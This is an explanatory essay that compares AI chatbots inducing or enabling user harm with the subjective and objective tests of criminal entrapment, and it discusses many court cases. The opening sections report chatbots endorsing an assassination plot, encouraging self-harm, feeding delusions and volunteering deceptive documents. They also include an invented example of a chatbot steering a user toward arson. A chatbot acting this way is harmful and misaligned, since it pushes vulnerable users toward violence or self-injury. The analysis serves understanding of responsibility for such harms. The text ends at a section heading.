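# Did the AI create the intent or only help? Entrapment tests and chatbot-linked harm

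## What it means for an AI to induce a harm rather than enable it

Many people now have long private conversations with chatbots, including general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika, which play a friend or lover. Some users have injured or killed themselves or other people, and relatives, investigators and courts have asked what the conversations contributed. An AI induces a harm when it leads a person towards an act they were not otherwise ready to commit. It enables a harm when it helps someone who already means to commit it. Criminal courts draw a similar line in entrapment cases, where a defendant argues that an undercover police officer talked them into the crime. Judges in these cases look at either the defendant's disposition or the officer's conduct.

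Two invented conversations show the difference between enabling a harm and inducing it. In the first, a man called Paul tells a chatbot that he is going to burn his former business partner's van on Friday night and has already bought the petrol. He asks whether the yard where the van is parked has a night watchman and when the pub opposite closes, and the chatbot finds out and tells him. In the second, Paul writes late at night that his partner has cheated him and that he is too angry to sleep. He asks for nothing. The chatbot agrees that the partner is a thief, asks what the partner cares about, and after an hour says that people like that understand only loss and that the van would be easy to burn. Paul replies that this had never crossed his mind, and on Friday he burns the van.

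The act and the damage are the same in both stories. The stories differ only in the conversation and in what Paul had in mind before it began.

### The terms, and the ground between them

*Inducement* is conduct that creates a real risk that someone will cause a harm they were not otherwise ready to cause. Offering a chance is not enough, so a chatbot that happened to mention an unlocked yard would not have induced Paul. The chatbot in the second conversation went further by picking the target and supplying the reason. *Encouragement* is approving or strengthening an intention the person has already voiced. *Enablement* is giving means, information or opportunity to someone who already intends the harm, as the first chatbot did with the details about the watchman and the closing time.

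*Predisposition* is a person's readiness to commit the harm before the AI, or the police agent in a sting, first influenced them. The *baseline* is what the same person would have done with no AI conversation, or with a specified different one. The choice of baseline can change the verdict. The first chatbot may have made no difference compared with no conversation, since Paul could have walked past the yard and looked. But it may have been decisive compared with a chatbot that asked him what had happened and kept him talking until Saturday.

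A single reply can encourage and enable at once. OpenAI (2025) gives an example in its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. A user who feels incredible after two nights without sleep asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland tomorrow, to "connect the final dots". The reply that OpenAI marks as a violation praises the user's energy and lists the flights. In another example, a distressed user believes that newscasters can read their thoughts. The bad reply not only agrees but adds to the delusion by bringing up hidden microphones and cameras, which the user had not mentioned.

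Intentions also come in degrees. Paul might have pictured the van in flames once and forgotten it. He might have wavered for a week, buying petrol one day and giving it away the next. Or he might have resolved to burn the van if he ever found the yard unwatched. In that last case, telling him that nobody guards the yard on Fridays both gives him information and prompts him to act, so enabling is very hard to distinguish from inducing. If he was wavering, a little approval might be enough to make up his mind, even though he raised the idea himself.

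Real cases fall in this middle ground. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) recounts the English case of Jaswant Singh Chail, who told a companion chatbot that he was planning to assassinate a member of the royal family. The chatbot called this "very wise" and later assured him that he would manage it. Police arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence, and the judge found that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason he went ahead. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025), which builds test conversations out of reported cases, describes a chatbot as strengthening a user's commitment to an assassination plot and his progress "from ideation to planning". In such a case, nobody can say that the chatbot merely provided information or that it gave the user the idea. Any estimate of how much it strengthened his commitment is an inference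 from what he wrote and did.

The degrees are harder to judge because a chatbot's conduct changes with the user's state and because its influence can build up over time. *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) tested companion apps with simulated users at different stages of a suicidal crisis. The apps moved towards active facilitation with users who had reached the planning stage, so the worst replies may turn up in conversations with people who were already closest to acting. Krook (2025), in *Manipulation and the AI Act*, warns that a chatbot can reinforce a person's negative state over weeks, months or years, through exchanges that each look insignificant, until the person does something they would not otherwise have done. He notes that manipulation in the legal sense can mean inducing someone to take a course they did not originally intend, and finds deception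 or trickery common to all the definitions he reviews. Inducement as defined above needs no deception, so it could cover the second chatbot even if nothing it wrote about the partner was meant to deceive.

### Who started it, and how directly the AI took part

In *The Dark Side of AI Companionship*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) made the best-known attempt to classify an AI's role in harmful conversations. They collected six years of posts from a Reddit forum for Replika users, many of which included screenshots of conversations, and extracted 35,390 conversation excerpts from 10,149 people. Two researchers coded 2,000 of these by hand, and a language model coded the rest. About 29% of the excerpts contained harmful behaviour by the chatbot, from sexual harassment to encouragement of self-harm. Users chose what to post, however, so that figure is weak evidence of how often Replika misbehaved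 in general.

For each kind of harmful exchange, Zhang and colleagues then asked whether the AI or the user initiated the harmful behaviour, and whether the AI took part directly, by carrying out or assisting the behaviour, or indirectly, by encouraging or allowing it. Combining the answers gives four roles.

| Role | Who starts | The AI's part | Example from Replika | Closest term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
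| Perpetrator | AI | Direct: does the harm itself | Tells a user "You're a failure" | None, since the AI's own words do the harm |
| Instigator | AI | Indirect: promotes or normalises an act | Volunteers that smoking is cool | Inducement, if it creates a real risk |
| Facilitator | User | Direct: joins in or supplies help | Offers to help a user who wants to drink to excess | Enablement |
| Enabler | User | Indirect: endorses the act or fails to object | Cheers on a user who talks of jumping off a building | Encouragement |

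The scheme's terms can mislead, because an "enabler" mostly encourages, while a "facilitator" does what enablement usually means. The categories are also broad, and the enabler category includes both a chatbot that applauds a suicidal message and one that fails to notice it. In the drinking example, Replika wrote that it would be its pleasure to help, but Zhang and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether the chatbot could have given any real assistance. A chatbot that offers help but provides none encourages the user without enabling the harm in the usual sense.

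Even so, the two dimensions matter to people who think about blame, and one developer uses nearly the same pair. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its model Claude to behave, holds uninstructed behaviour to a higher standard than instructed behaviour, and treats direct harm as generally worse than harm that occurs through someone else's free action. By analogy, it considers a financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unprompted more culpable than one who does so on the client's orders, and a locksmith who breaks into a house more culpable than one who teaches lockpicking to a future burglar. It adds that all four may have behaved wrongly.

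Neither dimension, however, covers what would have happened without the chatbot. Suppose that in the second conversation Paul already had petrol in the garage and a date in mind, but was too wary to say so. The chatbot still proposes the fire first, which makes it an instigator, but Paul had already decided to set it. Now suppose that Paul says in anger at the start, "I could burn his van", and doesn't mean it. The chatbot takes him seriously, returns to the idea for an hour and works out the details with him. Because Paul mentioned the fire first, the chatbot counts as a facilitator or an enabler, even though there would have been no fire without the conversation.

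It can also be hard to say exactly what was initiated. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbot interfaces, includes a conversation that the user's side opened with a prompt about vaccine conspiracies. ChatGPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then offered to draft a fictional whistleblower memo about tampered vials and a fake internal denial to go with it. Someone coding the conversation would call it human-initiated based on the topic but AI-initiated based on the proposed act.

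The fact that a suicide followed a chatbot conversation is weak evidence that the conversation induced it. According to OpenAI estimates reported by The Decoder, about 0.15% of ChatGPT's some 800 million weekly users, or 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal thinking or self-harm in October 2025. Presumably many of them had such thoughts before they opened the app, and some would have harmed themselves in any given week whatever the chatbot wrote.

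Knowing whether a person would have done the harm without the chatbot does not settle whether the chatbot induced it. *Causes, enablers, and the law*, by Frosch, Cowley and Johnson-Laird, explains the difference between a cause and an enabler with the example of a fire. Mary throws a lighted cigarette into a bush. Just as it is going out, Laura deliberately throws petrol on it, and the neighbour's house burns down. On the paper's account, Mary is the enabler because without her cigarette there is no fire, whatever Laura does. Laura is the cause because her petrol is sufficient once the cigarette is there. Both women made a difference to whether the house burned. A chatbot that gives a determined person the one fact they lacked is in Mary's position. The harm would not happen without it, but it contributed nothing to the person's intention. Whether a chatbot induced a harm therefore depends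 on whether the person would have come to intend it without the chatbot, which is a separate question from whether they would have done it.

### Who needs the distinction

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Causation in the Law* (2005) describes three uses of the idea of a cause: to predict what will happen under given conditions, to explain something that has happened, and to determine how far an agent is responsible for an outcome. With chatbots, these uses belong largely to different people.

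Evaluators test a model to predict its behaviour and choose a fix. If the model tends to raise harmful acts unprompted, the developer has to change what it volunteers, and Zhang and colleagues recommend bias audits and careful content moderation. If the model goes along with users who arrive with a plan, it needs a way to recognise the plan and interrupt. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses the four roles this way to test AI counsellors. It crosses the roles with seven kinds of harm, such as gaslighting and fostering dependence, and has a simulated client search for the worst conversation it can draw from each of eight models. Overall success rates ranged from 91% to nearly 100%. These results show developers where a model can fail, but the rates don't carry over to ordinary conversations because the simulated client was steering towards failure.

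For an evaluator, the predisposition of any particular user hardly matters. Anthropic suggests imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, and choosing the reply that is best for the whole group. The answer about the night watchman enables harm if Paul already has petrol in the garage, and may induce it if he is only brooding, but the developer has to pick one reply for both cases. The developer can then test whether a different reply helps. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* (2026) did this with simulated conversations that had begun to go wrong, replacing one worrying chatbot message with a calmer one and letting the conversation continue. The two versions of the conversation still differed five exchanges later. The study scored the chatbot's later messages, so it doesn't show what a real person would have done.

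An investigator explaining one death or attack cannot average over a thousand users. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without the conversation, but this is awkward to apply to talk. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, people decide for many reasons at once, and sometimes nobody can be sure that removing one reason would have changed the decision, only that the reasons together were enough. An investigator may be able to report only that the chatbot contributed.

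A court can hold only people and bodies such as companies legally responsible, so it cannot assign liability or punishment to the chatbot itself. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the roles they define for AI could guide how responsibility is allocated. When the AI is a perpetrator, they would hold its developers accountable for the algorithm's behaviour. When it is an instigator, they point to the developers' design choices, and when it is a facilitator or an enabler, to the organisation's failure to build safeguards. A defendant company will reply that the user chose freely. That argument is intuitive, and Summers, in *Commonsense Causation in the Law*, finds support in experimental psychology for the principle that free choice matters to judgements of cause.

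People still intuitively assign some blame to the helper, though. Frosch and colleagues gave 86 students across three experiments short stories like the one about Mary and Laura, and asked how responsible each character was, how long a prison sentence they deserved and how much they should pay in damages. The students judged causers more harshly than enablers on all three measures, and the order in which the story mentioned the two made no reliable difference. But they also judged a causer more harshly when the story had no enabler, which the researchers take as a sign that some of the blame had shifted to the enabler. The samples were small and consisted mostly of young women, and in the stories one person made another's wrongful act possible without persuading them to commit it, so the results bear more on enablement than on inducement.

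The law can be stricter than the students. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* cites an English appeal ruling that even a small act of encouragement is enough to make someone a party to another person's crime. More generally, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists advising, encouraging, helping and providing opportunities among the grounds for legal responsibility when they motivate or enable others to harm themselves or third parties. The subject therefore includes suicide and self-injury as well as assault and arson. Harm to oneself can be treated somewhat differently, though. Anthropic, for example, gives some weight to a user's consent when only the user is at risk, but asks for more care when the user may be vulnerable. These two considerations conflict when a user is in a suicidal crisis.

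## The subjective and objective tests of entrapment

Courts first had to distinguish inducing a crime from enabling one when police began catching offenders by posing as their customers and accomplices. Early judges had little sympathy for defendants who blamed the person who tempted them. In 1864 a New York court traced this excuse to Eve and the serpent and predicted that no civilised legal code would ever accept it. The Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, quotes that opinion in *United States v. Mayfield* (2014). By about 1900 some American courts were accepting the defence, and their judges soon disagreed about its purpose.

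Federal courts and most American states use the subjective test, which depends on whether the particular defendant was predisposed to commit the crime. Its supporters wanted to spare people who would have stayed innocent if the police had left them alone. Supporters of the objective test wanted to stop courts from lending their authority to police misconduct, so that test depends on whether the officer's conduct would have led a normally law-abiding person to offend.

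### The subjective test

The U.S. Supreme Court first accepted the defence in *Sorrells v. United States* (1932). Two years earlier, a Prohibition agent posing as a furniture dealer had visited Sorrells, a North Carolina factory worker who had served in the same army division as the agent in the First World War. When the agent asked for whisky, Sorrells answered that he did not fool with it. After an hour or more of talk, some of it about the war, and three to five requests, Sorrells left and returned with half a gallon, which he sold to the agent for $5. The trial judge refused to let the jury consider entrapment, and Sorrells was sentenced to eighteen months in prison.

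Chief Justice Hughes, writing for the majority, held that the jury should have considered the entrapment defence. He reasoned that Congress could not have meant the liquor law to punish "otherwise innocent" people whom government officers had lured into breaking it. This makes the defendant's innocence the main issue, so Hughes added that anyone who pleads entrapment must accept a searching inquiry into their conduct and predisposition. The evidence about Sorrells was mixed, since he had held the same job for six years without missing a pay day, but three prosecution witnesses testified that he had a reputation as a rum runner. Hughes also left open whether the defence could ever apply to crimes that were especially "heinous or revolting".

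In *Sherman v. United States* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted Joseph Sherman's entrapment defence despite his criminal record. Sherman was trying to give up heroin when he met Kalchinian, another of his doctor's patients, who was working as an informer while facing drug charges. Kalchinian said his own treatment was not working and asked Sherman to find him a supplier. Sherman refused, then avoided the question, then hesitated, before finally buying heroin for both of them. Kalchinian paid little more than his share of the cost.

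The prosecution relied on two old convictions, for selling drugs nine years earlier and for possessing them five years earlier. Chief Justice Warren found that these could not prove Sherman was ready to sell when Kalchinian approached him, particularly as Sherman was trying to quit using drugs. He also did not treat the later sales as independent choices, because they resulted from the same persuasion. The evidence was so one-sided that the Court ordered the case dismissed without another jury trial.

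Sorrells and Sherman had both resisted, but *United States v. Russell* (1973) involved people already committed to the crime. An agent gave a group in Washington State a scarce ingredient for methamphetamine in return for half of what they made. The group was already making the drug, and obtained the ingredient from other sources before and after the agent's delivery. Russell conceded that he might have been predisposed, and the U.S. Supreme Court held by five votes to four that this concession defeated his entrapment defence.

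The defendant in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hampton v. United States* (1976) also lost, although he claimed that a government informer had supplied the heroin he was convicted of selling to government agents. Three justices thought that police misconduct could never be a defense for a predisposed defendant, and that the remedy for crimes by the police was to prosecute the police. Justices Powell and Blackmun, whose votes decided the case, thought that outrageous police conduct might still, in rare cases, bar a prosecution under the constitutional guarantee of due process. The subjective test therefore gives almost no protection to a person who already intended the crime, even when the government provides something essential to it.

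In *Mathews v. United States* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court said the entrapment defence has two related elements, government inducement and the defendant's lack of predisposition to commit the crime. Mathews, a federal official charged with taking a bribe, wanted both to deny criminal intent and to plead entrapment. The Court allowed defendants to do both if a reasonable jury could find entrapment. Justice Scalia, concurring, saw no need for a separate element of causation because, he reasoned, a jury that finds inordinate inducement and no predisposition will almost inevitably conclude that the inducement caused the crime.

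Defendants need only some evidence of both elements to put the entrapment defence before a jury. Under *Mayfield*, a judge who decides before trial whether they have met this standard must take their account of the facts as true. The burden then passes to the prosecution to disprove at least one element beyond reasonable doubt. The Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Anderson* restates the "some evidence" standard in a case about an online sting, in which an FBI agent and the defendant exchanged hundreds of messages before arranging to meet.

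### *Jacobson* and the timing of predisposition

When someone accepts a criminal offer at once, courts usually infer that the person was already willing to commit the crime. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Jacobson v. United States* (1992), the defendant accepted readily, but only after government agents had been writing to him for more than two years.

In February 1984, Keith Jacobson, a 56-year-old Nebraska farmer, ordered two magazines from a California bookstore. They contained photographs of naked boys, though he testified that he had expected men of 18 or older. The magazines were legal, but within three months Congress made it a crime to receive sexually explicit depictions of children by mail. Postal inspectors then found Jacobson's name on the bookstore's mailing list.

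The mailings began in January 1985 with a letter from an invented "American Hedonist Society", which said its members had the right to read what they wished. Jacobson joined and filled in a questionnaire, saying that he enjoyed sexual material about pre-teens but opposed paedophilia. In May 1986 a fictitious research company wrote to him, and he replied that he was interested in teenage sexuality. A fictitious lobbying group then sent him a second survey and claimed to be campaigning against laws restricting sexual freedom. Jacobson wrote back that the freedom of the press was under attack.

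An inspector then became Jacobson's pen pal under the name Carl Long. The inspector used "mirroring", a tactic of reflecting whatever interests the other person expressed. Jacobson told him that he liked men in their late teens and early twenties, and stopped writing after two letters.

By March 1987 the Postal Service had investigated Jacobson for 26 months and had no evidence that he had ever intentionally possessed child pornography. The Customs Service then sent him a brochure from a fictitious Canadian company. He placed an order, which nobody filled. Next the Postal Service wrote to him as the "Far Eastern Trading Company", dismissing concern about pornography as "hysterical nonsense" and promising a way to get material past customs. Jacobson asked for the catalogue and ordered a magazine showing boys engaged in sexual activity. Agents delivered a photocopy and arrested him. In his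 house they found the 1984 magazines and the government's own mailings, but nothing else to suggest that he collected such material. At trial he said the talk of hysteria had made him curious.

The government admitted that it had induced the crime, so the main question was whether Jacobson was predisposed to commit it. The Court overturned the conviction by five votes to four. Justice White accepted that Jacobson had become predisposed by May 1987, but the prosecution had to prove that he was predisposed before the government first approached him, and that his predisposition was not a product of its attention. The only evidence from before the mailings was a single lawful order. White gave it little weight, because most people obey the law even when they disapprove of it. He thought Jacobson's replies to the surveys revealed certain inclinations but hardly implied that he would commit the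 crime. White also inferred that the mailings had put substantial pressure on Jacobson to obtain the material as part of a fight against censorship. He added that if the agents had simply offered the material at the outset and Jacobson had promptly ordered it, the defence would probably not have reached the jury.

Justice O'Connor, dissenting, stressed that agents had given Jacobson only two chances to buy child pornography, and that he had ordered both times and written that he would order more. She saw no substantial pressure in letters he could have thrown away. In her view, courts should measure predisposition from the moment the government first suggests the crime, and the surveys and political letters had suggested nothing illegal. She feared that every defendant would now blame some earlier contact for creating the desire. A bribe-taker, for example, might say the agent's description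 of the money had planted the idea. She read the letters differently from White, and she also rejected the majority's holding that messages can make someone ready to commit a crime even if they never propose one.

### Willing but unable: *Hollingsworth*

Jacobson had never shown any reluctance to buy. In the Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Hollingsworth* (1994), Judge Posner concluded from this that willingness alone is not predisposition. The defendants, Pickard, a dentist, and Hollingsworth, a farmer, had advertised a bank in Grenada for sale. The government responded to the advertisement, and a jury convicted both men of money laundering.

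During the argument, the judges asked the government's lawyer about an imaginary case. Agents ask a man whether he would like to make money as a counterfeiter, and he says he would but knows nothing about it. They buy him a printer, paper and ink, teach him the method and hire his staff, so that he only has to press a button. Then they offer him $10,000 for some of the notes. The lawyer conceded that this man would have a strong entrapment defence, even though he was willing from the start and nobody had threatened him or offered him an overwhelming reward.

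Posner wrote that predisposition also has a "positional" element. A person's training, experience, occupation or acquaintances must make it likely that some real criminal would have drawn them into the crime if the government had not. A lack of equipment does not by itself establish entrapment, since someone who has the whole plan and needs only the means is still predisposed if another supplier might very well have provided them. But a willing novice would probably not have committed the crime without the agents, so giving him enough help can count as creating the crime, even though they never had to change his mind.

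Posner's court split six to five, and other judges have hesitated to follow it. The First Circuit read *Jacobson* more narrowly, as a rule against tempting people in ways that private criminals ordinarily would not. A Fifth Circuit panel adopted the positional requirement and reversed a money-laundering conviction because of it. The full court then vacated that part of the ruling without deciding whether the requirement was sound, because the defendant had never raised it. Crimes that need a partner also pose a problem for the requirement. McAdams, in a law review article, quotes the objection that nobody is ever "positionally" able to bribe an official unless the official cooperates.

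### *Mayfield*'s definitions and the predisposition factors

Twenty years after *Hollingsworth*, the same court tried to settle what both elements of the defence mean in the case of Leslie Mayfield. Mayfield had served time for burglary and an armed carjacking, and had been out of prison for about four years when a co-worker, secretly a government informer, invited him to sell cocaine. He declined. The informer then proposed robbing a house where dealers stored their drugs. By Mayfield's account, he refused for weeks while the informer raised the plan daily, talked about his family's needs and showed off an expensive truck. When Mayfield's car was damaged in an accident, the informer gave him $180 for repairs. The informer later pointed to Mayfield's old gang tattoo, which Mayfield took as a warning to repay the debt quickly, and he agreed to the robbery that day.

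The drug house did not exist. An undercover agent posing as a drug courier led Mayfield and three other men to a storage facility, where other agents arrested them and found guns and bulletproof vests in their van. The trial judge barred the entrapment defence, the jury convicted, and Mayfield received 322 months in prison, almost 27 years. A three-judge appeal panel upheld the conviction 2–1, reasoning that only someone already predisposed would join such a dangerous robbery. The full Seventh Circuit rejected that reasoning and ordered a new trial.

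It defined inducement as solicitation plus something more that risks drawing in a person who would otherwise have stayed out of the crime. The extra conduct could be repeated persuasion, fraud, threats, harassment, a reward beyond what the crime normally brings, or a plea based on need, sympathy or friendship. It need not be extraordinary. Sorrells, Sherman and Jacobson had all agreed to fairly ordinary transactions, and their cases were entrapment, or possible entrapment, because of how the agents had brought the transactions about.

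Other authorities set different thresholds for inducement. The Second Circuit, which covers New York, counts almost any government proposal of a crime as inducement and relies on predisposition to decide who was entrapped. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors, requires at least persuasion or mild coercion, an appeal to need or friendship, or a promise extraordinary enough to blind an ordinary person to their legal duties.

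On predisposition, *Mayfield* covers two kinds of people. Some were ready and willing to commit the crime and likely would have done so without the government. Others actively wanted to commit it but had not yet found the means. An urge that a person resists does not count. The court called the idea "chiefly probabilistic, not psychological", since it concerns what the defendant would probably have done. Judges and juries in that circuit weigh five factors:

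- the defendant's character or reputation
- whether the government first suggested the crime
- whether the defendant acted for profit
- whether the defendant showed reluctance that the government's persuasion overcame
- the nature of the inducement or persuasion

No single factor settles whether a defendant was predisposed, but reluctance matters most. Past crimes count for more if they are recent and similar to the one charged, so a past burglary does not by itself show a predisposition to sell drugs. The stronger the inducement, the less a defendant's eventual agreement shows about their earlier state of mind.

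The ruling is less clear about when the defendant must have been predisposed. One passage requires predisposition before the defendant's first exposure to government agents, as *Jacobson* does, but the summary requires it at the moment the government first proposed the crime. These moments are usually the same in a street drug sting, but they were more than two years apart in Jacobson's case. There, the choice between them would decide whether the mailings count as part of the inducement or as evidence that he was already predisposed.

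### The objective test

Justice Roberts agreed in 1932 that Sorrells's conviction could not stand, but he rejected the majority's reasoning. Sorrells had intentionally done what the liquor law prohibited, and Roberts thought reading an unwritten exception into the law amounted to rewriting it. He rested the defence on the court's duty to protect "the purity of its own temple". He therefore thought a judge should decide the issue and stop the prosecution whenever entrapment came to light. In his view, the defendant's reputation and record were irrelevant because they could not justify an officer in creating a new crime. Justices Brandeis and Stone joined him.

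Justice Frankfurter turned this principle into a working test in his concurrence in *Sherman*, which three other justices joined. He wrote that police may offer only inducements likely to draw in people who are ready to commit the crime, and not people who would normally resist ordinary temptation. He considered it irrelevant whether the intention began with the defendant or the police, since in every sting the police originate the plan for the particular crime. He wanted the judge to consider the setting, the nature and secrecy of the crime, and how offenders usually carry it out. In Sherman's case, he objected above all to the repeated requests combined with an appeal to the two men's shared experience of addiction. He also expected written rulings to give police guidance that a jury's bare verdict cannot.

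The American Law Institute adopted a version of this test in its Model Penal Code (1962), a template for state legislatures. Under section 2.13, officers entrap someone if they knowingly give the false impression that the conduct is legal, or if they use persuasion that creates a substantial risk that people who are not ready to commit the offence will do so. The defendant must prove entrapment to a judge on the balance of probabilities. The defence is unavailable to people who cause or threaten bodily injury to anyone except the person who entrapped them.

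California's Supreme Court adopted an objective test in *People v. Barraza* (1979). An undercover agent had repeatedly telephoned Barraza, a former heroin addict who worked at a drug treatment centre. Barraza testified that he finally put her in touch with a dealer to get rid of her. The court held that entrapment depends on whether the officer's conduct was likely to induce a normally law-abiding person to commit the offence, so the defendant's character and predisposition are irrelevant. It gave two main examples of what an officer may not do. The first is to create a motive other than ordinary criminal intent, for instance by appealing to friendship or sympathy. The second is to make the crime unusually attractive, for instance by promising that it is legal, will go undetected or will bring an exorbitant reward. Unlike Roberts and Frankfurter, the California court left the decision to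 the jury.

### Abuse of process and unfair trials

Courts outside the United States often treat entrapment as a reason not to hold or continue a trial, so they don't have to describe the defendant as innocent. In *R. v. Mack* (1988), an informer pressed a former drug user for six months, at one point with a veiled threat, before the man supplied cocaine. The Supreme Court of Canada held that a judge should halt the proceedings if the police offered someone an opportunity to commit a crime without reasonable suspicion of that person or a genuine inquiry under way, or if they had either of these grounds but went further and induced the crime. The accused must prove entrapment on the balance of probabilities.

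American law differs on the requirement of suspicion. Justice O'Connor worried in her *Jacobson* dissent that lower courts might read the majority as requiring reasonable suspicion before any contact, a condition the Supreme Court had never imposed. The FBI's 1980 guidelines did restrict inducements, however, requiring either signs that the target was involved in similar crime or an operation designed to attract people who were already predisposed.

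The House of Lords, then the highest court for England and Wales, took a similar approach in *R v Looseley* (2001). Judges in England and Wales can halt a prosecution as an abuse of the court's process, and a useful guide is whether the police did more than present an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit the crime. Looseley had readily agreed to supply heroin to an undercover officer, and his conviction stood. In a case heard with his, officers had won a man over with cheap cigarettes and repeatedly asked him for heroin, though he said he was not really into it. The Lords approved the trial judge's decision to stop that prosecution.

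In *Teixeira de Castro v. Portugal* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights assessed entrapment under the right to a fair trial. Two plain-clothes officers had asked a man with no criminal record for heroin, and he had obtained it from someone else. The court found that the officers had gone beyond investigating "in an essentially passive manner" and had instigated the offence, which made the trial unfair from the outset. It also noted the lack of evidence that he was predisposed, so a court that focuses on official conduct may still consider what the officers had reason to believe about their target.

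### Where the tests disagree

Suppose an undercover officer calling himself Vic takes a market stall next to two traders, Ray and Nina, to catch people who buy stolen phones. One afternoon he tells them both that his son needs an operation. He offers them a box of stolen phones at a tenth of the usual black-market price and promises that nobody can trace the phones. Ray, who has sold stolen phones for years and has a customer waiting, agrees before Vic finishes speaking. Nina has never dealt in stolen goods, and she refuses. Vic shows both traders a photograph of the boy and keeps pleading, and after an hour Nina takes half the box.

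Under the subjective test, Ray is guilty and Nina has a good defence. Vic used sympathy and an extraordinary bargain on both of them, but Ray was ready to buy before he met Vic. Under the objective test, a judge would probably let them both go, because Vic's pitch created the same risk in each case that a law-abiding trader would give in.

The *Russell* majority objected to results like this, in which people who planned a crime themselves go free merely because the police used methods that might have seduced someone else. It also feared giving judges a "chancellor's foot" veto over policing. The phrase comes from an old complaint that justice in England's courts of equity varied with each chancellor as much as the length of his foot. Frankfurter answered that some guilty people must go free if courts are to refuse to support improper methods. He added that the police could still go after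 ready offenders with offers that would attract only such people, as Vic could have done by offering Ray the usual price.

Convicting Ray while acquitting Nina also conflicts with Frankfurter's view that if police solicit two suspects at the same time and in the same way, one should not go to jail merely because of his record. Justice Stewart, dissenting in *Russell*, added that the subjective test lets police put much more pressure on people with convictions, confident that the record will later prove predisposition. The test also lets prosecutors introduce rumours and past misdeeds that courts normally exclude, and a jury may treat them as evidence of guilt. Stewart doubted that the defence can be about innocence, because someone tempted into the same offence by a private criminal has no entrapment defence, even though they may be no more predisposed than someone tempted by the police.

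Defenders of the subjective test reply that a claim of inducement means little unless the court knows whom the police approached. Judge Learned Hand, in an earlier appeal in Sherman's case, thought that if prosecutors could not answer such a claim with evidence that the defendant was ready to commit the crime, they might never secure convictions for secret crimes. Hughes held that defendants who claim entrapment invite the inquiry into their own readiness. Later rulings limit how far a criminal record can count against a defendant. Sherman went free despite two drug convictions, and Mayfield won the chance to argue entrapment despite a conviction for a violent robbery. A jury may still simply dislike a defendant with a record. The argument about private tempters is harder to answer, and the majority in *Russell* saw some appeal in such criticisms but declined to change the rule.

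In another version, Vic doesn't mention a son and asks the going rate for the phones. Nina, who finds it almost impossible to refuse anyone directly, politely declines twice but agrees when he asks a third time. She will probably lose under the objective test, since three civil requests would not persuade most law-abiding traders. Under the subjective test, a jury could find that Vic's persistence overcame her reluctance and that she would never have bought stolen phones otherwise. But a court following *Mayfield* would first have to accept that three requests went beyond an ordinary offer.

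A court applying the objective test can soften this result by considering the person's situation. The California court asked how the conduct would affect a normally law-abiding person in the circumstances of the case, including how the suspect had responded to earlier approaches. The Canadian court listed exploiting a particular vulnerability, such as addiction or a mental disability, among the signs of entrapment. Nina would have a better argument if Vic had known she could not say no and had kept asking for that reason.

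## How sting cases prove, and fail to prove, predisposition

Under the subjective test, a court must decide what a person was ready to do before anyone tempted them, often with little evidence except what they said and did afterwards. Stings are useful for examining that inference because agents often keep the emails or tapes, so judges can follow the persuasion message by message, as they could with a chatbot's logs. In two American appeals involving such records, one court freed the defendant and the other upheld a 25-year sentence, and the judges in each case disagreed about what the same words proved.

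### *Poehlman*: six months of emails

Mark Poehlman had served nearly 17 years in the US Air Force when he told his wife that he could not stop cross-dressing. She divorced him, and the Air Force made him retire early. Lonely and depressed, he looked for a partner in online discussion groups, and in the summer of 1995 he answered an advertisement from "Sharon", a persona invented by federal agents looking for child molesters. The agents presented her as a divorced mother of three who wanted someone to understand her family's "unique needs".

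In his majority opinion in *United States v. Poehlman* (2000), Judge Kozinski of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, went through the emails by date. On 27 July Sharon wrote that she wanted someone who did not let society's views stand in the way and could help with her children's "special education". Poehlman replied on 31 July that he would treat the children as his own, and wrote mostly about the relationship he hoped to have with her. She answered that she was looking for a "special man teacher" for them. On 2 August he told her that he didn't know what she expected him to teach them "other than proper morals". She said he had not understood, ruled out any relationship with her, and asked what the first lesson would be, adding that she liked to watch. On 3 August he agreed to teach the children whatever she wished, and for the first time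 he described the lessons in sexual terms.

They corresponded for about six months. Sharon kept asking for more detail and said more than once that she would find another teacher if he was not interested. He proposed marriage twice and offered to move across the country. When he travelled from Florida to a California hotel to meet the children, agents arrested him. He served a year in a state prison, and a federal court later sentenced him to 121 months for the same trip. The Ninth Circuit held by two votes to one that no reasonable jury could have found him predisposed, and ordered his release.

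Kozinski gave the most weight to the first few messages, because Sharon had influenced them least. Poehlman had a chance to take up an ambiguous hint in those messages and moved away from it. The later emails were explicit and enthusiastic, and the government called them its best evidence, but each one answered a pointed suggestion from Sharon. Poehlman could have written them whether his interest was years old or had begun with her, so they could not show his state of mind before the sting. There was no other evidence of an earlier interest. Agents had searched his home thoroughly and found no sign of a sexual interest in children, and neither his former wife nor anyone else had testified to one.

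Judge Thompson, dissenting, read the same emails and concluded that Poehlman had raised the crime himself. Sharon's messages were deliberately vague, and Poehlman conceded at trial that she never explicitly told him to have sex with the children. He made the first sexual remark about them and proposed each specific act. Thompson also cited Poehlman's comment to an undercover agent in the hotel room that he had "always looked at little girls". Poehlman testified that he meant women over eighteen, but Thompson thought a jury could disbelieve him. Kozinski answered that Sharon's meaning in the emails was obvious, particularly once she had rejected the innocent interpretation.

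The two judges had dated messages in front of them and still disagreed about who had introduced the crime. They also lacked an important message, Poehlman's original reply to the advertisement, which he wrote before Sharon had sent him anything. The government could not produce it, so the court relied on his undisputed account of it.

### *Cromitie*: the same recordings, read two ways

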